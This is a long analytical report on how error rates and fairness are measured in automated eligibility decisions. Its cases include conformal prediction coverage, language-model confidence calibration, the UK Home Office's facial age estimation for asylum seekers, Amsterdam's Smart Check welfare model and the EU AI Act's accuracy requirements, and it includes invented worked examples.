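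1. Take cases with known answers that the system did not learn from.
2. For each case, calculate how poorly the system's output fits the true answer. A simple measure of misfit is 1 minus the score the system gave that answer.
3. Put the misfits in order and choose a cut-off. With 999 cases and a 95% target, it is the 950th smallest.
4. For each new applicant, keep every answer whose misfit is no higher than the cut-off.

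Suppose the cut-off is 0.8. An applicant with an eligibility score of 0.9 gets the set "eligible", and one with a score of 0.1 gets "not eligible". An applicant with a score of 0.6 gets a set with both answers, and the office could send that case to a person.

The promise holds even for a poor classifier, provided that new applicants come from the same population as the test cases, but it applies only to the average over everyone. If coverage is 96.1% for nine-tenths of people and 85% for the remaining tenth, overall coverage is 0.9 × 96.1% + 0.1 × 85%, or about 95%. The set omits the true answer for 15% of the smaller group, nearly four times the rate for everyone else. As with overall accuracy, the office could keep its 95% promise even if the set omitted the true answer for everyone in group B.

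### Equal coverage and unequal decisions

Romano, Barber and colleagues (2019) argue in *With Malice Towards None* that coverage should be the same for every group. They tested this on survey data by predicting how much medical care 15,656 Americans used. Because the answer was a number, the method produced a range instead of a set. With a 90% target, one pooled version covered 92.0% of non-white people and 87.1% of white people. Using a separate cut-off for each group brought both figures to about 90%, but the ranges were then about 15% wider for white people.

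Romano and colleagues accept that some people may consider ranges of unequal width unfair. They reply that a wider range accurately shows that the system's predictions are less certain for a group, which may prompt someone to collect better data.

Separate cut-offs also need enough test cases from each group. With fewer than 19 from group B, the office could guarantee 95% coverage only by giving every member both answers. With 20, the case with the worst misfit would set the cut-off for the whole group.

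Cresswell and colleagues tested what happens when people use such sets to make decisions. They recruited 600 participants, 200 for each of three tasks, and randomly divided each task's participants into four arms of 50. One arm had no help. The others saw sets with pooled coverage, sets with equal coverage for each group, or sets built to have a chosen average size. The target coverage was 90% for all three kinds. Each participant answered 50 questions after 20 practice ones.

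For each group, the researchers calculated the factor by which the sets improved the odds of a correct answer. The table gives the largest factor divided by the smallest, so 1 means every group benefited equally.

| Task | Groups compared | Chosen average size | Pooled coverage | Equal coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge occupation from a photograph | age | 1.11 | 1.26 | 1.51 |
| Judge occupation from a biography | gender | 1.34 | 1.12 | 1.33 |
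| Judge emotion from a voice | gender | 1.02 | 1.01 | 1.28 |

Equal coverage made the benefits more unequal than pooled coverage did in all three tasks. The researchers say this happened because a system can raise coverage for a group whose answers are harder to predict only by giving that group longer lists of answers, which help people less. In the photograph task, equalising coverage increased the largest difference in average list length between groups from 0.75 answers to 3.16.

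Cresswell and colleagues therefore recommend equal set sizes rather than equal coverage. The biography results fit this advice poorly, because the sets with a chosen average size were almost equally long for women and men, yet the benefits were as unequal as under equal coverage. Some estimates for individual groups were also not statistically significant.

The tasks had between eight and 20 possible answers, while an eligibility decision has two. In eligibility decisions, raising coverage for group B would mean sending more of its members to a human reviewer. This should reduce wrongful automatic refusals, but eligible people benefit only if the reviewers decide well and quickly. The office should also compare false-exclusion rates after review.

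*Equal Opportunity of Coverage in Fair Regression* (2023) proposes equal coverage among people with the same true outcome. This standard is closer to the question of wrongful exclusion because it compares eligible people with each other. In one example, a method designed to equalise overall coverage covered about 65% of low-income men but only 55% of low-income women. The paper proves that a system cannot perfectly satisfy both standards.

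### What a face-matching score of 95 means

Some scores look like probabilities but measure something else. Amazon's Rekognition software compares two photographs of faces and returns a similarity score from 0 to 100. The Amazon Web Services guide *Rekognition face matching* leaves the threshold for a match to the customer, suggesting 95 as an example for identity checks and 80 for finding people in photos and videos.

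In 2018, Amazon gave police inconsistent advice on what confidence threshold to use for facial recognition. The American Civil Liberties Union had used Amazon's software to compare members of Congress with 25,000 arrest photographs and received 28 false matches. The Business and Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amazon recommends 99% or higher confidence match when using facial recognition* reproduces Amazon's reply, which said the default threshold of 80% was unsuitable for public safety and recommended 99%. Route Fifty's *Why confidence matters in facial recognition systems* (2018) quotes an Amazon spokesperson who recommended at least 95%. Neither threshold is a measured probability that a match is correct.

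The laboratory iBeta measured the error rates at a threshold of 95 in six groups defined by skin tone and gender. In the worst group, about 1.2 in a million pairs of photographs of different people scored above the threshold. The software rejected at most about one in 3,550 pairs of the same person. The photographs were sharp and well lit, which helps explain why this rejection rate is much lower than the refusal rates of 10% or more in the US government's test of complete identity checks.

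The chance that a match is right also depends on how many faces the software searches. In a one-to-one identity check with few impostors, nearly every match at 95 would be right. If an agency instead searched a million faces for people applying twice, then at 1.2 errors per million, an honest applicant would match 1.2 strangers on average, and about 70% of honest applicants would match at least one. AWS warns that larger collections carry a higher risk.

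AWS's wording can mislead customers. On its product page, *Amazon Rekognition Image*, AWS offers to measure the "likelihood" that two faces belong to the same person, and its technical documentation, *CompareFaces*, mentions a "similarity confidence score". The documentation does recommend human review before any decision that affects someone's rights or access to services.

### How reliable language models' confidence is

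An agency that uses a language model can prompt it to rate its confidence in each answer. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) tested such ratings from 11 models on six sets of questions. The models' average stated confidence was 88%, but they were right 79% of the time. They tended to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones. When they had to guess a person's age at death to within a year, their average confidence was 34.2% and their chance of being right was 9.6%. Their confidence ratings may therefore be least reliable in doubtful eligibility cases, where an official would most need them.

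Those models are now old, but newer ones had similar problems. *ConfidenceBench* (ffrench-Constant, 2026) tested 15 models on 200 unpublished questions. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored best on stated confidence. The most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and several models scored worse than random guessing with correctly stated confidence.

Two studies come closer to eligibility decisions. In *LLM-Assisted Abstract Screening with OLIVER* (2025), models decided which research abstracts to include in a review. Their stated confidence was poorly calibrated, often worst in the models that found nearly all the relevant abstracts. *TrialJev* (2026) scores whether patients are eligible for clinical trials, and it computes the score from the model's internal output instead of asking the model to state its confidence. Among predictions where the larger version's confidence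 averaged 0.98, its accuracy was 0.94, so it made three times as many errors as its confidence implied. A variant with almost the same overall accuracy, 81%, had less than a third of the larger version's calibration error.

Evidence about particular groups is thin and mostly comes from other tasks. Cruz and colleagues used 17 models to estimate whether people in US Census data earned more than $50,000. In the worst case, a Black person received a score 0.17 lower on average than an Asian person with the same true probability. A lender using these scores with a threshold of 0.5 might accept an Asian applicant who scored 0.60 and refuse an equally qualified Black applicant who scored 0.43. Most of the models did not show such a large gap, and all 17 date from 2024 or earlier.

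Testoni and Calixto (2026), in *Calibrated?*, gave nine models 2,364 medical exam questions and added one sentence about the patient's sexual orientation or religion. They measured confidence by how consistently a model answered the same question ten times, rather than by asking the model how confident it was. Describing the patient as homosexual reduced accuracy in all nine models, by between 0.3 and 7.2 percentage points, although not every drop was statistically significant. GPT-4.1-mini's accuracy fell by 3 points while its confidence barely changed, so an official watching the confidence score would have had no warning of the drop.

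A good calibration result does not rule out unequal treatment. *EQUITRIAGE* (2026) tested five models that assigned emergency patients to levels of urgency. Among patients assigned to the same level, the largest gap between women's and men's hospital admission rates ranged from 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points across the models. DeepSeek-V3.1 tied for the smallest gap, but it showed the strongest gender bias when the researchers compared its answers for patients who differed only in gender.

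Sabir, Kängsepp and Sharma (2026), in *The Confidence Trap*, propose a gender-specific calibration measure, but they tested it on how models interpret pronouns. None of these studies measured, for each group, how reliable a language model's stated confidence is when the model decides whether real people are eligible.

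## Setting the threshold and repairing the gap

A score or an estimate affects people only when an operator compares it with a threshold. Moving the threshold can reduce false exclusion without improving the software, but it also increases false inclusion. The UK Home Office faces this trade-off in its plan to estimate asylum seekers' ages from photographs.

### A photograph at the border

The Home Office, the UK's interior ministry, intends to use facial age estimation from 2027 for some people who arrive without documents and claim to be under 18. Its guide to the plan, *Facial age estimation* (2026), explains that developers train the software on photographs of people of known age. The software then converts a new photograph into numbers and estimates an age. Officers would use it only when they doubt a person's claimed age, and would still make the decision.

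At present, officers treat such a person as an adult only if two of them independently conclude that the person's appearance and demeanour "very strongly suggest" someone "significantly over 18". Otherwise they treat the person as a child and transfer the case to a local authority, which often assesses the person more fully.

An eligible person here is a child, so a false exclusion means treating a child as an adult. According to *Classified Before Heard* (Jha, 2026), the child goes into adult accommodation, may face detention, and loses safeguards such as having a responsible adult present at the asylum interview. The child cannot appeal against the first decision and can challenge it only through judicial review. A false inclusion can also do harm, because an adult may be housed or taught with children. But the local authority has a chance to correct that mistake, while nobody automatically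 reviews a finding that someone is an adult.

A simple formula shows how the costs of the two errors should affect the threshold. Let *p* be the probability that the person is a child. Treating them as an adult does less expected harm than treating them as a child only if:

*p* < harm of a false inclusion ÷ (harm of a false inclusion + harm of a false exclusion)

If the two errors are equally harmful, officers should treat someone as an adult whenever the probability that the person is a child, *p*, is below 50%. If a false exclusion is nine times as harmful, they should do so only when *p* is below 10%. The Home Office's phrase "very strongly suggest" implies a low *p* but doesn't specify a number. The software estimates only an age. The probability that someone with an estimate of 20 is a child depends on the size of the software's errors and on the true ages of the people officers use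 it on.

### What an average error conceals near 18

Developers usually report the accuracy of these systems as a mean absolute error, the average difference in years between estimated and true age, counting overestimates and underestimates alike. According to the Home Office, the best result on visa photographs has improved from 4.3 years to 3.1, and even the top systems have an error of about 2.5 years for people aged 16 to 18.

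The average error doesn't show whether estimates are too high or too low. If one program estimated every 17-year-old to be 14½ and another estimated them all to be 19½, both would have an average error of 2.5 years. Only the second would wrongly exclude anyone, and it would exclude every 17-year-old.

Real errors go in both directions. If the estimates follow a bell curve centred on the true age, with an average error of 2.5 years, the software classes about 37% of people who have just turned 17 as 18 or over, and about 26% of those who have just turned 16. If every estimate were one year higher, the average error would rise only from 2.5 to 2.6 years, but the software would class half of those who have just turned 17 as adults.

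Smaller errors would not remove the problem. The UK Parliament's research office, POST, reports that one supplier, Yoti, gives an average error of 1.3 years for ages 13 to 17. On the same bell-curve assumption, Yoti's software would still class about 27% of people who had just turned 17 as adults.

The Home Office's guide also says the software tends to be better at judging whether someone is above a threshold than at estimating an exact age. This is more reassuring for shops, where many customers are decades older than 18, than for asylum cases, where most unaccompanied children who apply are 16 or 17, according to EIN's *Report warns of risks in using AI facial age estimation*.

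### The leaked test of seven algorithms

The Home Office had tested the technology more than a year before it published the guide. It refused to release the results, but Lighthouse Reports obtained a leaked copy, dated April 2025. Officials had run seven algorithms on 2.5 million images, mostly from visa and residence-permit records. Only a small subset showed asylum seekers. The images included photographs of about 500 people from their first encounter with officials, which is when most age disputes begin.

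The leaked report mainly discusses the best-performing supplier, which it doesn't name. On average, that supplier's software estimated 17-year-olds to be over 18. *Home Office knew AI age checks for migrant children were flawed* (The Independent, 2026) reports that for one in 20 people aged 17½, the software's estimate fell outside the range from 14 to 22½, which extends 3½ years below the true age but five years above it. If the estimates followed a bell curve with equal numbers beyond each end of this range, the software would class about 55% of 17½-year-olds as adults, even though its average error would be only about 1.8 years.

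The average error for Sub-Saharan African males was double that of other groups. For Sub-Saharan African girls under 18, the average error was 4.6 years, so an overestimate of that size would put a 14-year-old girl's age at 18.6. This average counts overestimates and underestimates alike, so it does not prove that the typical 14-year-old girl would be classed as an adult. But the software tended to overestimate minors' ages, and people from Sub-Saharan Africa were 36% of those whose age officials assessed in 2025.

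The first-encounter photographs were "routinely worse" than photographs of the same people taken months later. Officials also suspected that the stress of the journey made people look older. They could not tell whether photograph quality or stress had more effect on the estimates.

### Cognitec's results on US photographs

In May 2026 the Home Office named the German company Cognitec as the supplier of its algorithm. Cognitec was among the seven suppliers in the leaked test, but may not have performed best. NIST (2026), the US standards agency, separately tested Cognitec's newest algorithm on four sets of American photographs. These included "application" images from interviews at immigration offices and lower-quality "border" images that officers took with webcams.

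NIST publishes the share of 16-year-olds the software estimates to be at or above each possible age threshold. NIST calls this share a false positive rate, while the leaked Home Office report calls the equivalent error a "False Reject". In an asylum case, this share is the false-exclusion rate for 16-year-olds. Lighthouse Reports extracted the numbers behind NIST's charts and found that, at a threshold of 18, the software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults on application images and more than two-thirds on border images. Jha attributes the border-image figure to the leaked report, but it comes from NIST's data.

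The results also varied by region of birth. Across the four sets, the software classed more than half of 16-year-old West Africans as adults, compared with less than a quarter of 16-year-old Eastern Europeans. Differences between the sexes were less consistent, with boys more likely than girls to be classed as adults on border images but less likely on application images.

These results may not match those at the UK border, where the most common nationalities on small boats are now Eritrean and Sudanese. NIST counts Sudan as East African and does not include Eritrea in its regional comparison, so the West African figures may be too high or too low for the people most likely to face the check. NIST's card also gives detailed results only for ages 16 and 25. The rate for 17-year-olds, who are closer to the threshold, is probably worse than the rate for 16-year-olds.

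### Raising the challenge age from 18 to 24

An operator can allow for errors by setting a "challenge age", a threshold above the legal one. Online retailers often use 25, so customers whose estimated age is under 25 have to prove they are over 18. In an asylum case with a challenge age of 24, the software would class a person as an adult only if it estimated them to be 24 or over.

Lighthouse Reports found that raising Cognitec's challenge age reduced the number of 16-year-olds classed as adults but increased the relative difference between groups. A West African 16-year-old was more than twice as likely as an Eastern European one to be classed as an adult when the challenge age was 18, and more than ten times as likely when it was 24.

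An invented example shows why this happens. Suppose the software's age estimates for 16-year-olds follow a bell curve in each group, with a standard deviation of 2.5 years and an average of 18.25 for group W and 16 for group E. The estimates for 20-year-olds have the same spread and average 20.

| Challenge age | Children in W classed as adults | Children in E classed as adults | Ratio | Gap | 20-year-olds classed as children |
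|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 | 54% | 21% | 2.5 | 33 points | 21% |
| 21 | 14% | 2.3% | 6 | 11 points | 66% |
| 24 | 1.1% | 0.07% | 16 | 1 point | 95% |

A threshold of 24 is so high that only extreme overestimates reach it. Towards its ends, a bell curve drops proportionally faster, so a group whose curve lies slightly further to the right has many times more extreme values. Raising the threshold therefore tends to increase the ratio even when it helps both groups.

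As in the benefit scheme, the gap measures the harm more directly than the ratio, so it is a better guide for setting the threshold. In the example, raising the challenge age from 18 to 24 prevents 529 wrongful adult findings per 1,000 children in group W and 211 per 1,000 in group E. An official who looked only at the ratio would keep the challenge age at 18 and leave more than half of group W's children classed as adults.

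The ratio still matters after the official has chosen the threshold, because a ratio of 16 means that nearly all the remaining mistakes fall on one group and the software still overestimates its members' ages. If a minister later lowered the threshold because too many adults were getting through, the large gap would return.

That pressure is likely. The leaked report warned that a challenge age of 25 would class a "large" number of adults as minors. Local authorities would have to assess them, and some might live among children in the meantime. But officials used an "over 25" standard for their own judgements between 2019 and 2021, and the Helen Bamber Foundation, a charity for refugees and survivors of torture, wants the government to restore it. The Home Office has not said which challenge age it would use with the software, if any.

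### How often officials make the same mistake

The case for the software depends partly on how well officers decide without it. According to EIN's *Home Office releases asylum age dispute statistics as Helen Bamber Foundation warns*, officials judged 1,885 people who claimed to be children to be adults between July and December 2025. Later assessments found that 326 of them, or 17%, were children, and 377 cases were still pending. If all 377 were also children, the share would be 37%. Another 936 people never had a full assessment, so nobody knows how many were children.

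The 17% is a share of adult findings, not a false-exclusion rate. Over a slightly longer period, officials found the person to be an adult in 51% of initial decisions. If the same share applied from July to December, they treated about 1,800 other people as children. The false-exclusion rate would then have been at least 15%, with the minimum reached if all 1,800 were children and there were no further mistakes among the 1,885.

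Higher figures come from smaller pools of cases. The Helen Bamber Foundation found that local authorities decided that 52% of the young people referred to them from adult accommodation or detention in 2025 were children. In an inspector's sample that Jha describes, 22 of 29 people whom officials had treated as adults turned out to be children. Both figures cover only cases that reached a local authority, so they have the same weakness as figures from appeals. Biometric Update's *From phrenology to performance data, UK immigration age estimation debate intensifies* reverses the meaning of the 17%, reporting it as people whom officials had wrongly identified as children.

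Officials therefore make many mistakes, but these percentages cannot show whether the software would make fewer. A useful trial would take disputed cases in which the person's age later became known, and compare the false-exclusion rates of officers alone, the software alone and officers using the software. The last comparison matters because the software's errors are not independent of the officers' errors. Officers would use it on people who look older than they claim, and it also estimates age from the face. If a 16-year-old looks 20 to an officer, the software may well estimate 20 too, and the officer would then be more confident in the same mistake.

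The Home Office told Lighthouse Reports that the software is an assistive tool that does not "overrule human judgement", and that officials will always treat people as children in uncertain cases. A Human Rights Watch researcher, quoted in Lighthouse Reports' *Asylum by Algorithm*, argued that this offers little reassurance because people tend to trust a computer's decision over their own. In Alon-Barkat and Busuioc's experiments, Dutch civil servants followed an algorithm's advice no more than a human expert's. But an officer who gave the software only as much weight as a colleague's opinion would still be adding a biased opinion to the decision.

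Cognitec declined to discuss the project. It said that demographic differences affect every algorithm in NIST's test, that its own differences are small compared with those of similarly accurate algorithms, and that image quality is often part of the cause. This reasonably defends Cognitec against its competitors, but if every algorithm is affected, that is also a reason not to use any of their products for this purpose.

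In July 2025 a minister told the UK Parliament that the technology could be fully in use during 2026, subject to testing. The Home Office now plans to test it throughout 2026 and has commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to review the results, but has not yet published any from these trials. It disbanded its scientific committee on age assessment in July 2025. Tim Cole, a medical statistician who sat on the committee, told The Independent that the technology was "hideously inaccurate" and that the department had turned down his offer to review its test. In October 2026 the campaign group Foxglove was still pressing the home secretary, through *Email Shabana Mahmood*, to release the plan's impact assessments. In *The UK’s Discriminatory AI Experiment on Child Refugees* (2026), Human Rights Watch calls on the government to scrap the plan.

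### Repairs to the inputs and the model

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error only by increasing the other. To reduce both, an operator has to give the system better information or improve how it uses the information it has.

Improving the inputs is often the simplest repair, as when E-Verify added naturalisation and passport records. Cognitec's software classed 16-year-olds as adults about half as often on application images as on border images, which suggests that better cameras and lighting would help. But the two sets show different people, so image quality may not explain the whole difference. Even on the application images, the software classed more than a third of 16-year-olds as adults. The Home Office could also photograph people again after they had rested, but by then it would usually have made the initial decision.

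Retraining the model on more varied faces can also help. Biometric Update's *NIST biometric age estimation update show demographic, accuracy gains* reported in May 2026 that average errors and differences between groups were falling in the newest algorithms. But developers need photographs of people whose true ages they know, and these are hardest to get for young people who travel without documents. A UK government study that POST quotes described the shortage of representative data as the main obstacle and as unlikely to be fixed by the market.

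An agency could also switch to a different algorithm, but it cannot rely on a general ranking to choose one. Singal (2026), in *NIST age estimation results show why the best algorithm depends*, reports that the ranking changes with the demographic mix, the image resolution and the threshold. The agency therefore needs results for the groups it will assess and for the cameras and challenge age it will use.

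### Separate thresholds and human review

Hardt and colleagues showed that an operator can achieve equal opportunity by giving each group its own threshold. In the invented age example, thresholds of 20.25 for group W and 18 for group E would give both groups a false-exclusion rate of 21%. If the software also overestimates the ages of W's adults by 2.25 years, the higher threshold only cancels that bias, so W's adults are no more likely than E's to pass as children. If the age estimates for W were instead more scattered, the higher threshold would let more of W's adults through.

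An operator can apply separate thresholds only if it knows each person's group, which an undocumented traveller may be unable to prove. The law may also forbid treating groups differently.

In the invented benefit scheme, the most extreme version would be to accept everyone in group B. This would end all 240 of the group's wrongful refusals and add 396 wrongful acceptances. The office's accuracy would fall from 99.52% to 99.36%, so its printed figure would drop from "100%" to "99%". An office that judged the change by accuracy would reject it, even though the change would cut total wrongful refusals by more than half, from 436 to 196.

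Sending uncertain cases to a person is less drastic, but it works only if the system's mistakes have low confidence scores. Suppose the benefit office reviewed every refusal with a confidence score of 0.75 and the reviewers made no mistakes. In the earlier calibration example, there were 400 such refusals, and about 100 were wrong, including 70 in group B. The group's false-exclusion rate would fall only from 15% to about 11%, because the other 170 wrongful refusals in group B had high confidence scores and would not be reviewed.

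If the office reviewed all 636 refusals in group B, it would find all 240 mistakes, more than one for every three reviews. In group A, it would find about one mistake per 100 reviews. An office that knows its false-exclusion rates by group can therefore send a small team of reviewers where they will correct the most mistakes.

### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried to remove bias from its Smart Check model by changing the training data. The model gave each welfare application a risk score based on 15 characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. It flagged applications scoring above 0.56 for investigators, who could then ask for bank statements or visit the applicant's home. Payments might also be delayed.

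The city gave journalists unusual access. Lighthouse Reports designed tests that the city ran on its own data, and Lighthouse published the results for the original model.

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% | 1.53 |
| Flags that were wrong | 39.6% | 33.3% | 0.84 |
| All applicants wrongly flagged | 13.7% | 17.7% | 1.29 |
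| Wrongly flagged, among those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% | 1.70 |

The last row is the false-exclusion rate, but the city chose to equalise the measure in the third row because it wanted to spread the burden of wrongful investigations evenly across groups. That measure depends on how many people in each group needed no investigation, which the table implies was 53% of Dutch applicants and 40% of non-Dutch ones. If the city had reduced the non-Dutch figure in the third row to 13.7%, the false-exclusion rates would still have been about 26% for Dutch applicants and 34% for non-Dutch ones. The city could therefore have met its own standard while a non-Dutch applicant who had done nothing wrong was about 30% more likely to be flagged than a Dutch one.

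When the city tested the model on past applications in 2022, it was also nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one, and 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. Human caseworkers had the opposite pattern, wrongly flagging women and Dutch nationals more often.

The city then reweighted the training data, which consisted of about 3,400 past investigations. Suppose an invented set of 1,000 investigations found problems with 240 of 600 Western applicants (40%) and 260 of 400 non-Western ones (65%). Reweighting makes some cases count for more than others during training:

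| Past cases | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Western, problem found | 240 | 1.25 | 300 |
| Western, no problem | 360 | 0.83 | 300 |
| Non-Western, problem found | 260 | 0.77 | 200 |
| Non-Western, no problem | 140 | 1.43 | 200 |

After weighting, problem cases make up half of each group, so the model is less likely to treat characteristics common among non-Western applicants as signs of risk. Amsterdam changed the weights in the same directions. In a new test, the model wrongly flagged almost equal shares of Western and non-Western applicants. The Municipality of Amsterdam's *Researchworthiness*, the model's entry in the Dutch algorithm register, still claims that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost all sensitive characteristics.

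The 2023 pilot on new applications did not confirm this. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the model processed nearly 1,600 applications, flagged more people than the city had intended and was no better than caseworkers at choosing whom to flag. It now wrongly flagged Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones, and women 22% more often than men.

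Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases had warranted investigation, whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of beneficiaries, so scores based on the training data would be too high for ordinary applicants. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold. The reversal of the bias is harder to explain, though chance may account for some of it. If the pilot had wrongly flagged 11% of 800 women and 9% of 800 men, a difference at least that large would arise nearly one time in five even if the model were equally likely to wrongly flag women and men.

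The original model was already more likely to wrongly flag full-time parents than other people. Reweighting by nationality also widened that gap, an effect the city did not look for. Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, had warned that correcting for one characteristic would not protect groups defined by more than one, such as migrant women.

In November 2023 the alderman responsible, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot. The project's manager had wanted to test for about another year, but conceded that the city could not "definitely" say the model was not discriminating. The city estimated it had spent €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consultancy Deloitte.

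Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, criticized the decision, pointing out that the city went back to caseworkers whose decisions it had also found to be biased. The complaint is fair, since nobody had corrected the caseworkers' bias and the city has repeatedly postponed a promised report on it. But the pilot gave no sign that the model was better than caseworkers at finding problems, so keeping it offered little benefit to justify the risk. Without a live test, the city would have had only the reassuring results from past applications.

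### Equality by making one group worse off

An operator can also close a gap by making the better-served group worse off. The invented benefit office, for example, could wrongly refuse 15% of group A too. Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell (2023) call this "levelling down" in *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* and argue that many current fairness methods do it, either by making every group worse off or by bringing the better-served groups down to the level of the worst. If a cancer detection program misses more cancers in one group than another, a method that only equalises the miss rates may make it miss more cancers in the better-served group.

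Software that searches for equal rates can automatically close the gap by worsening results for the better-served group, a change few people would propose openly. This requires no new information, whereas improving results for the other group may require better data or more money. An operator that publishes only the gap between the two groups would appear to have succeeded either way.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would instead require a minimum rate for every group. The invented benefit office might have to accept at least 99% of eligible people in each group. Group A already meets this standard, so the office could comply only by accepting 224 more eligible members of group B.

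*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) accepts that enforcing equality can level down, but defends equal rates as a test. It argues that justice determines what each person should receive, and that a fairness measure checks whether the unavoidable mistakes fall more heavily on one group. A minimum may be enough if it does not matter that one group reaches 100% and another only 90%. If the difference itself suggests that the system is biased against a group, the auditor still has to compare the rates. In the age example, a challenge age of 24 would meet a 98% minimum, but meeting it would not reveal the sixteenfold difference in the remaining errors.

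*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) suggests another reply, which is to combine equality with a baseline for each group so that an operator cannot reach equality by making the better-off group worse off. This answers the objection in principle, but an operator with poor data may be able to reach equality only by accepting many more ineligible people.

When places or money are limited, some loss for the better-served group may be unavoidable. *Resource-constrained Fairness* (2024) distinguishes this loss from the levelling down that a careless method causes, where one group loses and nobody gains. Suppose the benefit office could not accept any more people in total, so that admitting 224 more eligible members of group B meant refusing 224 eligible members of group A. Group B's false-exclusion rate would fall from 15% to 1%, and group A's would rise from 0.25% to 0.54%. The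 total number of wrongful refusals would still be 436, but each additional refusal in group A would allow the office to accept an eligible person in group B.

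## Writing and checking an accuracy statement

In that last example, the office's accuracy would not change, so readers who saw only that figure would not learn about the harm or the repair. A one-page statement can show both.

### What the statement should contain

- The decision, the people it concerns and the period covered.
- The threshold, and whether a high score helps or harms the applicant.
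- How the reviewers established who was eligible, and whether they relied on the same records as the classifier.
- The date of the test, because software, records and applicants all change.
- Counts as well as percentages, so that readers can see each denominator.
- Both error rates, for everyone and for each group, with margins of error.
- The number of unresolved cases. E-Verify's advertised accuracy counts these as correct refusals.
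- Enough decimal places to give the error rate two significant figures. An accuracy of 99.51% implies an error rate of 0.49%, whereas "100%" implies none.

### The invented scheme's "100% accurate", rewritten

Suppose the benefit office tests its classifier on a sample and finds error rates close to the true ones. It could then replace "100% accurate" with this:

> In the year to 30 September 2026, the office used a classifier to decide 100,000 benefit applications. The classifier scores how likely each applicant is to be eligible and refuses anyone who scores below 0.50. In October 2026, caseworkers reviewed random samples from both groups without seeing the classifier's decisions. They checked payslips and bank statements instead of the income register the classifier uses. The error rates exclude 30 people whose eligibility the caseworkers could not establish, all of whom the classifier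 had refused. Brackets show 95% margins of error. The rates for all applicants weight each group by its actual size.

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applications decided | 98,000 | 2,000 | 100,000 |
| Refused | 19,756 | 636 | 20,392 |
| Cases reviewed | 4,010 | 1,020 | 5,030 |
| Unresolved | 10 | 20 | 30 |
| Eligible people wrongly refused | 8 of 3,200 | 120 of 800 | – |
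| False-exclusion rate | 0.25% (0.13% to 0.49%) | 15.0% (12.7% to 17.6%) | 0.55% (0.42% to 0.79%) |
| Ineligible people wrongly accepted | 2 of 800 | 2 of 200 | – |
| False-inclusion rate | 0.25% (0.07% to 0.91%) | 1.0% (0.3% to 3.6%) | 0.27% (0.09% to 0.91%) |
| Accuracy | 99.75% | 87.8% | 99.51% (99.3% to 99.6%) |

Few people will read the whole table, so the office also needs a short version for press releases: "99.5% of our decisions were right, but we wrongly refused about one in seven eligible members of group B."

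A reader can check the figures against each other. In group B, 80% of the people with a known status were eligible, so the error rate should be 0.8 × 15% + 0.2 × 1%, or 12.2%, which agrees with the accuracy of 87.8%. Weighting the two groups' accuracies by their shares of applicants gives 99.51%. If a published statement fails a check like this, one of its percentages probably has a different denominator than the reader assumed.

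In the worst case, all 20 unresolved cases in group B would be eligible, making the group's false-exclusion rate 140 ÷ 820, or 17.1%. The margin of error for overall accuracy extends below 99.5%, so this test could not even confirm that "100%" was correctly rounded.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act will make parts of such a statement compulsory for "high-risk" systems. *Annex III* lists these systems, which include AI that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Hiring, credit scoring and asylum applications are also on the list, but checks on who may vote are not. The Act covers only AI, and one of its recitals excludes software that only carries out rules written by people, so a simple record match may fall outside it.

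Systems that only flag people for investigation are not exempt. The *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published in May, include the example of a system that flags benefit applications for possible fraud and leaves the decision to a caseworker. They class it as high-risk because a flag can lead to scrutiny, delay or refusal. This weakens the Swedish Social Insurance Agency's argument that an investigation is no disadvantage because a human makes the final decision.

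Three parts of the Act deal with accuracy:

- *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online text, requires providers, the organisations that develop the systems, to declare the level of accuracy and the metrics they used in the instructions for use.
- *Article 13* adds that the instructions must describe any known circumstances that could change the accuracy. "When appropriate", they must also give the system's performance for specific groups.
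- *Annex IV* requires a technical file containing the accuracy for specific groups, the metrics for potentially discriminatory impacts, dated and signed test reports, and an explanation of why the metrics suit the system.

The Act does not specify a metric. Article 15 only requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring accuracy. *Effective Implementation of Requirements for High-Risk AI Systems Under the AI Act* (2025), from the Brussels think tank CERRE, treats the meaning of "appropriate accuracy" as an open question. The invented office could declare a pooled accuracy of 99.52% and argue that it was not "appropriate" to include figures for each group in the instructions. That would be hard to defend if its technical file recorded a false-exclusion rate of 15% for group B, but the Act makes that file available to regulators, not to applicants. Recital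 74, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, urges providers to avoid "misunderstandings or misleading statements", but a recital guides interpretation and does not create a duty.

The instructions for use should at least become public, because *Annex VIII* requires providers to submit them to an EU database and *Article 71* requires that database to be publicly accessible and machine-readable. Public authorities that use a high-risk system must add a summary of their assessment of its impact on fundamental rights. But for systems used in law enforcement, migration and asylum, *Article 49* places the registration in a non-public section, and providers do not have to submit the instructions. Unlike applicants for a benefit, asylum seekers will therefore be unable to look up a system's declared accuracy.

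None of these accuracy duties applies yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the "Digital Omnibus on AI", formally the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), postponed them because technical standards and national regulators were not ready. The new dates are:

| System | Date |
|---|---|
| New high-risk systems of the kinds in Annex III, including benefit eligibility | 2 December 2027 |
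| Systems already in use by then | Only after a significant change in design |
| Systems intended for public authorities, even if already in use and unchanged | 2 August 2030 at the latest |

A benefit office that introduces a classifier before December 2027 and leaves its design alone could therefore wait until August 2030 to comply.

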